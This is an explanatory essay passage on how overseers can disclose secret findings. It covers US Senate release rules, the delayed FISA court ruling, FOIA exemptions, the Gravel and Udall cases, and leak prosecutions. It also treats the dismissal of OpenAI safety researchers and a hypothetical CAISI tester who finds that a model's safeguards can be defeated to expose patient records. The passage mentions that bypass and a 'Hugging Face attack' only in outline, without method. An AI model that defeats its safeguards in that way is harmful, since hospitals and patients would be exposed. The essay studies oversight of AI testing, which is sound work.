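The president can therefore delay publication, but a majority of senators can overrule him. If nobody stalls, the whole process takes about a month.

As far as is known, the Senate has never used section 8 to publish something over a president's objection. In April 2014 the committee voted 11 to 3 to seek publication of the summary of its report on the CIA's torture of prisoners, but it sent the summary to the executive branch for declassification. The two sides argued about redactions for months, and the summary came out in December. The House Intelligence Committee used a similar rule in 2018 to release a memo criticising the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, but President Trump wanted it published.

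The procedure is hard to use because a member who has found a danger needs a majority of the committee and, if the president objects, probably a majority of the Senate. Some of those votes must usually come from the president's own party. Senators may also worry that agencies will share less with a committee that has published their secrets.

The committee could have used section 8 to seek release of the March 2026 ruling, since the Justice Department had given Congress a copy. Wyden is not known to have requested a vote. He would probably have lost one, because Republicans held the majority and their chairman, Tom Cotton, wanted Section 702 renewed.

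### A deadline set by law

Wyden could also argue that the law already required the March ruling's release. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) explains that the government must publish significant FISA court opinions within 180 days. Officials can remove sensitive details or, in some cases, publish an unclassified summary of the legal conclusions instead.

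Officials have published awkward rulings under this law before. In July 2025, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025) released a January 2025 ruling in which the court refused to allow a proposed surveillance technique. When ODNI released a September 2024 ruling on Section 702, it redacted details about targets, techniques and technology but published the legal analysis.

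Most of what is known about the March 2026 ruling comes from the press and from Wyden. According to IBTimes UK, the *New York Times* and *WIRED* reported that the court had objected to filters that analysts used on communications the government had already collected. The filters could narrow a large set of results to one American's messages. The court considered this a search for that person, and since 2024 such searches have required approval, a written justification and a record. The court ordered the government to rebuild the filters but approved another year of collection.

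These filters also cast doubt on the government's evidence that the programme followed the rules. A government fact sheet published eight days after the ruling put the FBI's compliance rate for searches about Americans at 98.9% and did not mention the court's findings. Jake Laperruque argues in *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Homeland Security News Wire) that agencies did not log filtered searches as searches, so auditors could not review them and the annual count left them out.

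Unlogged searches could make the FBI's compliance rate look much higher than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that the FBI logs 10,000 searches and 110 of them break the rules, a compliance rate of 98.9%. If staff also ran 1,000 unlogged searches that broke the rules, the true rate would be 9,890 out of 11,000, or about 90%. The actual number of unlogged searches is not public, and Congress was being asked to renew the law without a public account of the problem.

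The 180 days ended on 13 September, but Section 702 was due to expire in April, so the deadline could not guarantee that the public would see the ruling before Congress voted. Similarly, Congress renewed Section 702 in 2018, the year before the government declassified a ruling that described multiple FBI abuses. In *Wyden Statement on New Revelations About Spying on Americans*, Senator Ron Wyden complained that Congress had accepted the FBI's refusal to count its searches for Americans, although the ruling showed that the FBI could count them.

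### A vote in exchange for release

On 13 April 2026 Wyden (2026) wrote to his colleagues, asking them to oppose any extension of Section 702 without reforms. He said the court had found "major compliance problems" and called on the government to declassify the matter so that Congress could debate it openly. He could now say that a court had found fault with the programme, which told the public much more than his hints of 2011 had.

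The law was due to expire on 30 April. That day Wyden offered the Senate a bill, S. 4444, to extend it for three weeks if the government released the ruling. According to a transcript of the debate, Wyden said the government could redact sources and methods, as it had done with earlier rulings. The government would have two weeks to prepare the document.

Wyden asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill quickly if no senator objects. Cotton objected, mainly because he thought a three-week extension was too short. He said the Senate was about to take a week off, which would leave only two weeks, and negotiators needed longer to discuss classified details in secure rooms with the officials who ran the programme. He also wanted to give Mark Warner, the committee's vice chairman, more time after a death in the family. Cotton proposed 45 days instead.

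The need for unanimous consent now helped Wyden, because he could block a quick vote on Cotton's extension. The Intercept reported that he refused to consent until Cotton and Warner agreed to write to the executive branch. In their letter, printed in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Wyden's office, they wrote that they expected the government to complete its review and publish the ruling within 15 days. Congress then passed the 45-day extension.

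Wyden had given his consent in exchange for a letter that only requested the earlier release, which S. 4444 would have required by law. The American Prospect pointed out at the time that the agencies could decline the request, and they did not publish the ruling by 15 May. By then the extension was law, and Wyden could not withdraw his consent.

Wyden had another chance, since the extension of Section 702 would run out in June. On 3 June he told senators that he had left a classified letter describing the court's findings at Senate Security, where they and their cleared staff could read it before voting. Two days later the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up a House bill to renew the law until 2029. The House rejected a short extension the following week, and the law lapsed on 12 June.

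The secret ruling may have influenced some votes, but the lapse also had other causes. House Democrats had refused to support the short extension because they objected to Bill Pulte, the acting intelligence director. Some senators also wanted stronger privacy protections regardless of the ruling.

The lapse also put less pressure on the government than Wyden might have hoped, because the programme could run without a renewal vote. EPIC's *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026) explains that surveillance the court has already approved can continue after the law expires, and the March ruling had approved the programme until March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Jay Clayton, who became intelligence director in July, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in collection.

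A senator in Wyden's position should therefore get the document released before giving consent, or write the release into the bill. Wyden first tried to write it into the bill, and settled for the letter only after Cotton objected. If he had kept refusing consent, the law might have lapsed that night, and supporters of surveillance would have blamed him.

### The missed deadline and the government's silence

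In July Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in writing that he expected the government to release the ruling before the legal deadline. The government missed that deadline. On 26 October Wyden and Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, wrote to Clayton and Blanche, accusing the administration of trying to renew Section 702 while keeping Congress and the public uninformed. They demanded the ruling by 6 November, along with a written explanation naming the officials responsible for the delay.

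The administration is not known to have explained the delay. The White House, the Justice Department and Clayton's office did not respond to *WIRED*. The Justice Department was reportedly appealing the ruling, which might have made officials reluctant to publish it. Turnover may also have slowed the review. Tulsi Gabbard resigned as intelligence director in May and Clayton was not confirmed until 28 July, though he still had more than six weeks before the deadline.

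Officials may also have expected the ruling to make renewal harder, as Wyden suspects. Until they give a reason, outsiders cannot tell this from a genuine disagreement over redactions.

Before the 13 September deadline, Wyden could only say that officials ought to release the ruling sooner. Afterwards he could accuse them of breaking the law and prove it from the date alone, without revealing anything secret. But the law sets no penalty for missing the deadline, and it leaves publication to the officials whose agencies the ruling criticises.

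The ruling was still secret in late November, while Congress considered whether to renew Section 702 before the end of the year. Warner said Congress could do so only by attaching the renewal to a larger bill. One possibility was a new funding bill, since temporary government funding was due to run out on 11 December. Supporters of surveillance were also pressing to use the annual defence bill. Wyden would have less leverage over a bill of that kind, because few senators would hold up the defence budget to get one court ruling released.

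### Britain's Russia report

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees the intelligence agencies, but it cannot overrule the prime minister on what to publish, as the US Senate can overrule a president. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the committee must send a report to the prime minister before publishing it. If the prime minister, after consulting the committee, considers that any material would harm the agencies' work, the committee must leave it out.

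In 2019 the committee finished a report on Russian activity in Britain, including attempts to influence politics. The agencies reviewed the text, and the committee sent it to Prime Minister Boris Johnson on 17 October. Its chairman, Dominic Grieve, expected a reply within about ten working days, in time for the report to appear before Parliament dissolved for an election. Downing Street said reviews usually took longer. The report was still unpublished when Parliament dissolved on 6 November, and Johnson cleared it on 13 December, the day after he won the election.

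The committee still could not publish the report, because the dissolution of Parliament had also dissolved the committee. Parliament did not appoint new members until July 2020, and they published the report on 21 July. The lack of a committee had delayed publication by seven months, on top of the eight weeks spent waiting for the prime minister.

The report said the government had not looked for evidence of Russian interference in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Voters might have wanted to know that before the 2019 election, in which leaving the EU was the main issue. Grieve was free to tell them that a finished report existed, and he did, but he could not tell them what was in it.

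The Act set no deadline for Johnson's answer, so he could wait until after the election without having to refuse publication. A better rule would let the committee publish after a fixed number of days unless the prime minister objected in writing to specific passages.

### Freedom of information lawsuits

Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for a document, and the agency normally has 20 working days to respond. If it misses that deadline, the requester can sue. A judge can read the disputed document privately and order the agency to release any part that it can separate from the secrets.

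EPIC requested the March ruling in October 2026 and sued the intelligence director's office on 24 November after receiving no response. According to EPIC, the court's order is now the only legal basis for the surveillance, which makes it more important for Congress and the public to read it.

The government can withhold information that it has properly classified, and judges usually defer to officials about what would harm national security. But EPIC has a stronger case than most who request classified records, because a separate law required the government to publish this ruling or a summary of it. The government would most likely release a redacted copy. That could still give the public what it needs, since the legal reasoning matters more to Congress than the technical details.

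An official release may not arrive in time. In a separate lawsuit about violations of the Section 702 rules, a judge gave the FBI until 10 April 2026 to process 28 pages of records, including its correspondence with Congress. The FBI missed the deadline, according to the Cato Institute (2026). In June, the Cato Institute was still seeking other records of such violations in a lawsuit it had filed in October 2024.

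Requesters like EPIC often have to guess what records exist, but Wyden could tell them the ruling's date and that it had found serious problems. An AI tester may not be able to reveal even that a test took place.

### The lawsuit over the White House AI framework

Outside groups have also tried to obtain the rules for the government's new AI tests. In August 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the voluntary framework under which the White House reviews unreleased models, and asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was using. On 1 September it sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices, as Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains. The group asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would speed up the release of the records while the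 case continued.

The first records arrived within two weeks. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reported that the government had produced 132 pages and redacted almost everything on them. The pages showed that two senior technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had been part of the discussions, but revealed very little about the framework.

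The lawsuit had at least forced officials to search for the records and made it easier to dispute their redactions. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer expected to soon agree on a schedule for further releases. But the administration later refused to hand over key documents.

*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) describes a letter in which more than two dozen organisations publicly pressed the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and the signatories included the free-market group Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen. They argued that secrecy could strengthen the largest AI companies, because smaller and open-source developers did not know the rules. They also asked officials to involve Congress.

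A letter like this has no legal force, but its signatories had influence in both parties, so the White House could not easily dismiss it as partisan. The request was also modest, because the framework is reportedly unclassified and publishing the rules would not reveal how any model had performed. For the same reason, a hospital would not learn from either the letter or the lawsuit whether a particular model was safe to use.

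### Which exemptions protect company data

A request for an actual test result would face more obstacles. The Freedom of Information Act has nine exemptions, and four of them are especially relevant:

- Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, which could include results from the new cyber benchmarks.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another law requires or allows the government to withhold.
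- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that someone outside the federal government has supplied.
- Exemption 5 covers some internal advice and drafts, which could include a tester's unfinished report.

Exemption 4 would protect much of what a developer tells CAISI about its model. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. To withhold such information, the government no longer has to show that release would cause the company substantial competitive harm, although a separate rule still requires agencies to foresee some harm. If an agency decides to release the information anyway, the company can sue to stop it.

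Exemption 4 applies to information obtained from someone outside the federal government. CAISI produces its own test results, so a bare finding such as "the safeguards failed" may not qualify unless it reveals something the developer supplied. But federal technology law may still let CAISI withhold the finding. Agencies that do joint research with a company under a cooperative research and development agreement can protect some of the resulting information for up to five years. CAISI has not published its contracts, so it is unclear whether this applies to its tests.

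British law is slightly better for requesters. AISI is subject to the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which lets it withhold information to protect a company's commercial interests or national security. To use either exemption, it must normally weigh secrecy against the public interest in disclosure, which the American exemption for company secrets does not require. The British exemption for information that a company supplied in confidence is harder to overcome, but it may not cover a finding that AISI made itself.

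### Why testers have no vote to trade

Wyden could bargain because the government needed something from the Senate. An AI tester has no similar leverage. A developer can release its model without a favourable report from CAISI or AISI, and the American government can run its framework without CAISI's consent. A tester could threaten to stop testing, but a developer that feared a bad result might welcome that.

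Testers also have no legal deadline to cite. The 180-day rule applies to court opinions about surveillance, and no equivalent rule requires CAISI to publish its findings about AI models.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, so testers would no longer depend on an invitation. The department would have to send Congress recommendations on how to oversee AI, but the bill sets no deadline for telling the public about a particular model's results.

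Congress could add a deadline, but 180 days would be far too long. If a developer plans to release a model in three weeks, the law would have to require the agency to publish at least the tester's conclusion before the release. The law should also specify what happens if the agency misses the deadline. For example, an independent board with security clearances could then publish a short summary.

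The ordinary procedures are currently too slow for the CAISI employee who found the patient-records weakness. A freedom of information request could take four weeks to produce just a first response, and a challenge to the classification could take 60 days. Her best chance is to get one sentence cleared for release quickly, ideally through an arrangement her agency made before the test.

Agencies use classification guides, which list the facts about a programme that are secret. Before testing begins, CAISI could ask the officials who write the guide to leave the bare conclusion unclassified. It could also ask the developer to approve two sentences in advance: "The safeguards met the agreed standard" and "The safeguards did not meet the agreed standard". If both accepted, officials and the developer would have agreed to the warning before they knew whether the model would fail.

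## Disclosing without permission, or resigning

An overseer who cannot get even one sentence cleared for release can still disclose the finding without permission or resign in protest. Legislators face the least legal risk in disclosing, because the US Constitution protects what they say in Congress.

### Gravel and the Pentagon Papers

The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause says that "for any Speech or Debate in either House" members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place", which includes the courts. The leading case on how far this protects a member who reveals secrets involved Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska.

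On the night of 29 June 1971, Gravel convened the subcommittee on public buildings that he chaired. He read at length from the Pentagon Papers, a Top Secret Defense Department history of decision-making on Vietnam, and placed all 47 volumes in the public record. Newspapers had begun printing extracts about two weeks earlier. A federal grand jury investigating the release summoned Leonard Rodberg, an aide who had joined Gravel's staff on the day of the reading. Gravel went to court to block the questions.

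The government argued that the midnight meeting was unauthorised. Gravel suggested that the war's cost affected how much money was left for public buildings, and the trial court declined to examine the subcommittee's motives. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), Justice Byron White wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court majority that he had "no doubt" Gravel was immune from questioning and prosecution over the meeting.

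The immunity also covered Rodberg's help with the meeting. White reasoned that senators cannot do their work without aides, so the law must treat an aide as the senator's "alter ego". But the protection belongs to the senator, who can withdraw it, and it covers only work that would be immune if the senator did it. A committee employee who helps draft a speech containing a secret is therefore protected unless the senator withdraws the immunity, which does not extend to phoning a reporter.

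Gravel had also reportedly arranged for Beacon Press, a publisher owned by a religious association, to print the papers. The Court ruled that this was "in no way essential to the deliberations of the Senate", so the grand jury could ask Rodberg about the arrangement and the source of the papers. Defense One's *The Nuclear Option in the Trump-Russia Investigation* (2017) says the FBI investigated Beacon Press. The clause also doesn't excuse crimes committed in preparing a speech. Gravel accepted that he could have been prosecuted if he had stolen the papers.

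In 1979 the Court applied the same limit to a senator's newsletters and press releases in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire*, a libel case. Wyden could therefore have described the phone records programme on the Senate floor in 2011 without risking prison, but he would not have been protected if he had repeated the description in a television interview.

Gravel's decision was easier than Wyden's in one respect, because he had not received the papers as an overseer who had accepted secrecy rules, and the Senate Intelligence Committee did not yet exist. The Senate never disciplined him.

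### Udall and the Panetta Review

Mark Udall lost his seat in November 2014. Within hours, transparency activists were discussing whether he should put the Intelligence Committee's report on CIA torture into the public record before he left, according to The Intercept (2014). Gravel urged him to do it. The committee and the White House were still arguing over redactions to the report's summary.

Defense One later claimed that Udall forced the summary's release by threatening to read from the report. The threat may have helped, but it was not the only pressure. In his speech the day after the release (Udall 2014, *SSCI Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program*), he said the committee had negotiated more than 400 disagreements over redactions down to a few.

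In the same speech, on 10 December, Udall revealed findings that were not in the summary. They came from the Panetta Review, a set of internal CIA documents begun in 2009 under the agency's director, Leon Panetta. The public already knew the review existed, and Udall said he had come "to disclose some of its key findings and conclusions". According to him, the review found that the CIA had repeatedly given Congress, the president and the public inaccurate information about whether torture worked, that it had often tortured prisoners before trying any other approach, and that in some cases it had no basis for deciding whether the prisoner knew anything critical.

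Udall argued that this was a current problem. In 2013, under John Brennan, the CIA had sent the committee a formal response defending the programme, although an internal review by its own staff had reached the opposite conclusions years earlier. Udall had asked for the complete review at a hearing that December, and Brennan had refused. Udall described the review's findings but did not publish the documents. Some supporters wanted him to release more of the committee's full report, which was almost 7,000 pages long, but he did not (Techdirt's *Mark Udall Wants To Release CIA Internal Review Of Torture Program* (2014)).

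The committee's rules forbid disclosing even a summary of classified material, but the Senate is not known to have disciplined Udall, who had less than a month left in office. His speech changed little. Time's *Mark Udall Outlines Secret CIA Torture Review on Senate Floor* reported that he called for Brennan to resign, but Brennan stayed until January 2017.

The committee's staff had taken a greater risk with the same documents. They moved a printed portion of the review from a CIA-leased building to the committee's secure offices because they feared that the agency was misleading Congress and might destroy the evidence. The CIA asked the Justice Department to consider prosecuting them. The CIA's inspector general later found no basis for the request.

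### Why Wyden and Udall kept the secret in 2011

After the 2013 leak, Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman argued that Wyden should tell Americans the truth even if that meant revealing some classified information. According to Lawfare's summary, he reasoned that the clause prevents anyone from prosecuting members who read secrets into the record. Gravel also called on both senators to follow his example, according to Demos.

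Government Executive's *Lawmaker Considered Blowing the Whistle on the NSA From the Senate Floor* (2013) reports that Wyden told *Rolling Stone* he had briefly considered exposing the programmes in the chamber. After Clapper's false answer, he instead had his staff call Clapper's office on a secure line to urge a correction. He had explained that he obeyed the secrecy rules to keep his committee seat, and he described Udall as bound by the same rules. He acknowledged to the interviewer that people with views like his might say "they would have done it differently" (HuffPost).

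The case for speaking in May 2011 is strong. Prosecution was very unlikely, and the senators needed to say only that the government was using Section 215 to collect records of almost all Americans' phone calls. That would not have revealed any target or current investigation. Congress was about to renew the law, and many House members had never been offered the briefing paper. The collection continued for another two years before the public learned of it.

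But the Senate could still have removed them from the committee. Wyden and Udall spent much of 2011 pressing officials about the email records programme, which ended that year. If they had disclosed the phone programme in May, they might have lost the access they needed for this. Wyden has since used his seat to find other problems, such as the CIA's bulk collection. None of this was certain at the time, but an overseer who gives up access can no longer use it to find later problems.

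If the senators had spoken without permission, agencies might have told the whole committee less, including members who had kept its secrets. The senators also could not be sure that disclosure would be harmless. They had seen evidence that the programme was of little use, but they did not know every operation that depended on it or how a suspect might react to the news.

Another argument, from fairness, is that a rule letting Wyden publish whatever he thinks the public needs would let a less careful senator do the same, perhaps with a misleading extract chosen to win support for a war. Wyden had also accused officials of relying on a private reading of the law, and that charge would have been harder to press if he had broken the Senate's rules on his own authority.

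Michael Stern, a specialist in congressional procedure, thought Ackerman's advice was hasty because the Senate already had a way to release secrets. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Senator Wyden Reveal Classified Information on the Senate Floor?* (2013) quotes him pointing to section 8, which lets a member request a committee vote on releasing them. Neither senator is known to have requested a vote in 2011. They would probably have lost, since the chairman, Dianne Feinstein, supported the programme, but a defeat would have made it easier to argue that they had no other option.

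Keeping access is the most persuasive of these reasons, but it also depends the most on circumstances. In 2011 both senators had years of oversight ahead of them. By December 2014 Udall was about to lose his access anyway, so he gave up much less by speaking.

### What testers and contractors risk

A CAISI employee who published the patient-records weakness would have no such immunity. She could be fired and prosecuted, and would lose any chance of testing the next model.

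Under American law, someone charged with leaking classified information cannot argue in defence that the public needed to know it, or that publication did more good than harm. Under section 793 of the criminal code, which is part of the Espionage Act, prosecutors must generally show that the leaker had reason to believe the information could harm the United States or help a foreign country. Daniel Ellsberg, who gave the Pentagon Papers to the press, tried to tell the jury in 1973 why he had copied them, but the judge would not let him. He went free because the judge dismissed the charges over government misconduct.

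Leaking even one document can bring years in prison. In 2017 Reality Winner, who worked for an NSA contractor, mailed a news organisation a classified report on Russian attempts to hack people involved in running American elections. She pleaded guilty and was sentenced to five years and three months in prison.

The law gives a little more protection to people who disclose unclassified information. Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that his agency planned to take marshals off certain flights to save money. The agency fired him. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the whistleblower law could protect him, because the agency's regulations, but no statute, had forbidden the disclosure. The ruling would probably not help a CAISI employee who revealed a trade secret, since a statute forbids that. She would have a better chance of protection if she released unclassified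 evidence that officials had suppressed a finding.

The lack of a public-interest defence in Britain's Official Secrets Act has already decided a court case. David Shayler, a former officer of the security service MI5, gave documents to a newspaper in 1997 and argued that he had acted in the public interest. In 2002 the House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected this argument, partly because he could have asked for permission to disclose and challenged a refusal before a judge. He was sentenced to six months in prison. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law, recommended adding a public-interest defence, but the National Security Act that Parliament passed in 2023 did not include one.

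Prosecutors sometimes drop a case instead of testing the law in court. In 2003 Katharine Gun, a translator at the intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked an American request for help in spying on United Nations diplomats before the Iraq war. Her lawyers planned to argue that she had acted out of necessity, to save lives. When the case came to court in 2004, the prosecution offered no evidence and she went free. Prosecutors might also drop a case against an AISI employee, but the employee could not rely on that.

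A private evaluator in England is better placed if she holds no government secrets. She usually faces only a civil claim, and judges in civil cases can weigh the public interest. In 1984 two former technicians at a company that made breath-testing machines gave a newspaper internal documents suggesting that the machines were unreliable. The Court of Appeal allowed publication because drivers might be wrongly convicted on the machines' readings. An evaluator who revealed that a hospital model's safeguards failed could make a similar argument, though it would be much weaker if she also published the attack that defeated them.

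### The dismissals at OpenAI

An employer can punish an alleged disclosure without proving it in court. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They were insiders, not overseers, but two had dealt with overseers. Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni also worked on.

The three safety researchers OpenAI fired had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to people familiar with the matter cited by the *Wall Street Journal* (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). Korbak, one of the three, wrote afterwards that OpenAI had told him, verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing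 of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)).

OpenAI's public account is broader and less specific. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct and several clear violations of its rules on handling information, but did not connect the dismissals to METR. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Global News, 2026) reports that the company also insisted the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

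A later *Journal* account, relayed by The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, gave more detail. OpenAI began investigating after a September article about the design of its Astra model. It suspected the three researchers of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly through disappearing Signal messages. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and then show their chats.

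Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking to the press and said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to inspection, said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

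OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said that she had asked the IT department to end that access, that it had failed to do so, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

The letter warned that the dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak. It argued that nobody at the company could tell what was allowed if conduct that was normal in September could end a career in October. It asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups and to keep its promise to host evaluators. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

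Outsiders cannot determine who is right. The researchers gave specific explanations that OpenAI could try to rebut, but they may not have addressed everything the company found. According to thezvi, OpenAI said the researchers' statements left out a further breach of trust. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and publishing it might reveal the information the company wanted to protect.

An employee who is unsure whether they may talk to an evaluator may decide not to, even if the conversation is allowed, and the evaluator then learns less. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. Apollo's rule is that OpenAI must be involved when unapproved employees approach the evaluator. This is clearer than the old arrangement but less useful to an employee whose concern is about OpenAI itself.

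### What a resignation can say

Resigning ends an overseer's access, as dismissal does, but it need not break any secrecy rule. In April 1984 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan announced that he would resign as vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, because the CIA was helping to mine Nicaragua's harbours and had not properly told the committee. The agency's director, William Casey, apologised, and Moynihan stayed. In June Casey signed an agreement to keep the committee better informed.

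Moynihan's threat worked partly because the press had already exposed the mining, so people understood his complaint. A tester who resigns over a secret finding cannot reveal why she left or which model failed. She can say she has left, criticise her employer's published policies and repeat facts that are already public. If her contract allows it, she might add that she could not do the job properly under its terms.

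An overseer's duty of secrecy usually continues after she resigns. People with US security clearances sign agreements that bind them for life, and some must submit later writing for review. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without that review. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his profits from it.

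Companies can also use money to discourage former staff from speaking. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. After press reports, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares and released former employees from the promise.

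A resignation without an explanation is hard to interpret, since the person may have left for a better job or because they were tired. When Fortune (2024) asked Kokotajlo why so many of OpenAI's safety researchers had left, he could not speak for all of them. He suspected that they, like him, believed the company was close to building AI with general human-level abilities and was not ready for the consequences. Even a recent colleague had to guess, and a customer or legislator could do little better.

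Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, gave his reasons when he left Anthropic in September 2026. He had not been an overseer. According to CBS News, he wrote that the people developing AI sincerely think it may kill everyone before the decade is over. He accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build more powerful models, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that he did not want to take part in a race to build self-improving AI.

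Coxon gave up a job at one of the leading companies to say this, which was credible evidence that he believed it. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone, which made it harder to dismiss Coxon as one disaffected employee. KJZZ reported that lawmakers also noticed.

Coxon's departure showed the public how worried an insider was about the whole industry, but an overseer usually needs to warn them about something much narrower, such as a dangerous model or a failed test. His reported statements identified neither, and a hospital could not have used them to decide which product to avoid. They also did not show that he knew something alarming that the public did not. The Hugging Face attack, which KJZZ says contributed to his decision to leave, had been public since July.

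### When breaking the rule might be justified

Philosophers have proposed tests for when a whistleblower may break a duty of secrecy. Richard De George developed an influential one in the early 1980s for engineers who discover that their employer's product is dangerous. He argued that an engineer may go public if the product threatens serious harm, she has reported the danger to her superior, and she has then exhausted the company's internal channels. He thought she has a duty to do so only if she also has evidence that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to expect that going public will work.

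Rahul Sagar adapted the idea to state secrets in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013). He argues that the disclosure must reveal an abuse of public authority, rest on clear evidence and pose no disproportionate threat to public safety. The leaker should also reveal as little as possible, and act openly so that others can judge her motives.

The patient-records weakness would meet some of these conditions, since attacks on hospitals could kill people and repeated trials could supply good evidence. The CAISI employee would still have to take the finding to the developer, her director and an inspector general, as far as the three weeks allowed. Under the condition of least disclosure, she could tell hospitals that the model's safeguards fail, but not how to rewrite the request. Sagar's first condition is harder to meet because a developer's unsafe product is not in itself an abuse of public authority,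 though officials who hid the danger to avoid embarrassment might be guilty of such an abuse.

The conditions can also conflict. The employee makes a harmful leak less likely by revealing less, but she also makes her claim harder for others to check. If she spends all three weeks on internal channels, she meets De George's requirement but warns the hospitals too late.

A deeper objection is that one person cannot judge the harm of releasing a secret. She may not know that another agency is already warning hospitals privately, or that attackers have part of the information and her disclosure would supply the rest. In 2016, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem they called the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many people can act alone, whether anyone does depends on whoever is most optimistic about the result.

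Suppose that 15 people know a secret that would do more harm than good if it came out. Each has a 2% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite, independently of the others, and acts on that conclusion. The chance that at least one of them releases it is:

1 − 0.98<sup>15</sup> ≈ 26%

Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that people in this position give weight to others' decisions not to act on the same information. This advice is sensible if the others judged the question on its merits, but much less so if they kept quiet because they feared prison or assumed that someone else would speak.

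Officials misjudge harm too. Erwin Griswold, the government's chief advocate before the Supreme Court, argued in 1971 that publishing the Pentagon Papers would endanger national security. In 1989 he wrote that he had never seen any trace of such a threat from their publication. A tester cannot assume that her own disclosure would be as harmless, because the Pentagon Papers were a history of past decisions, whereas a working attack on hospital software can hurt people as soon as someone uses it.
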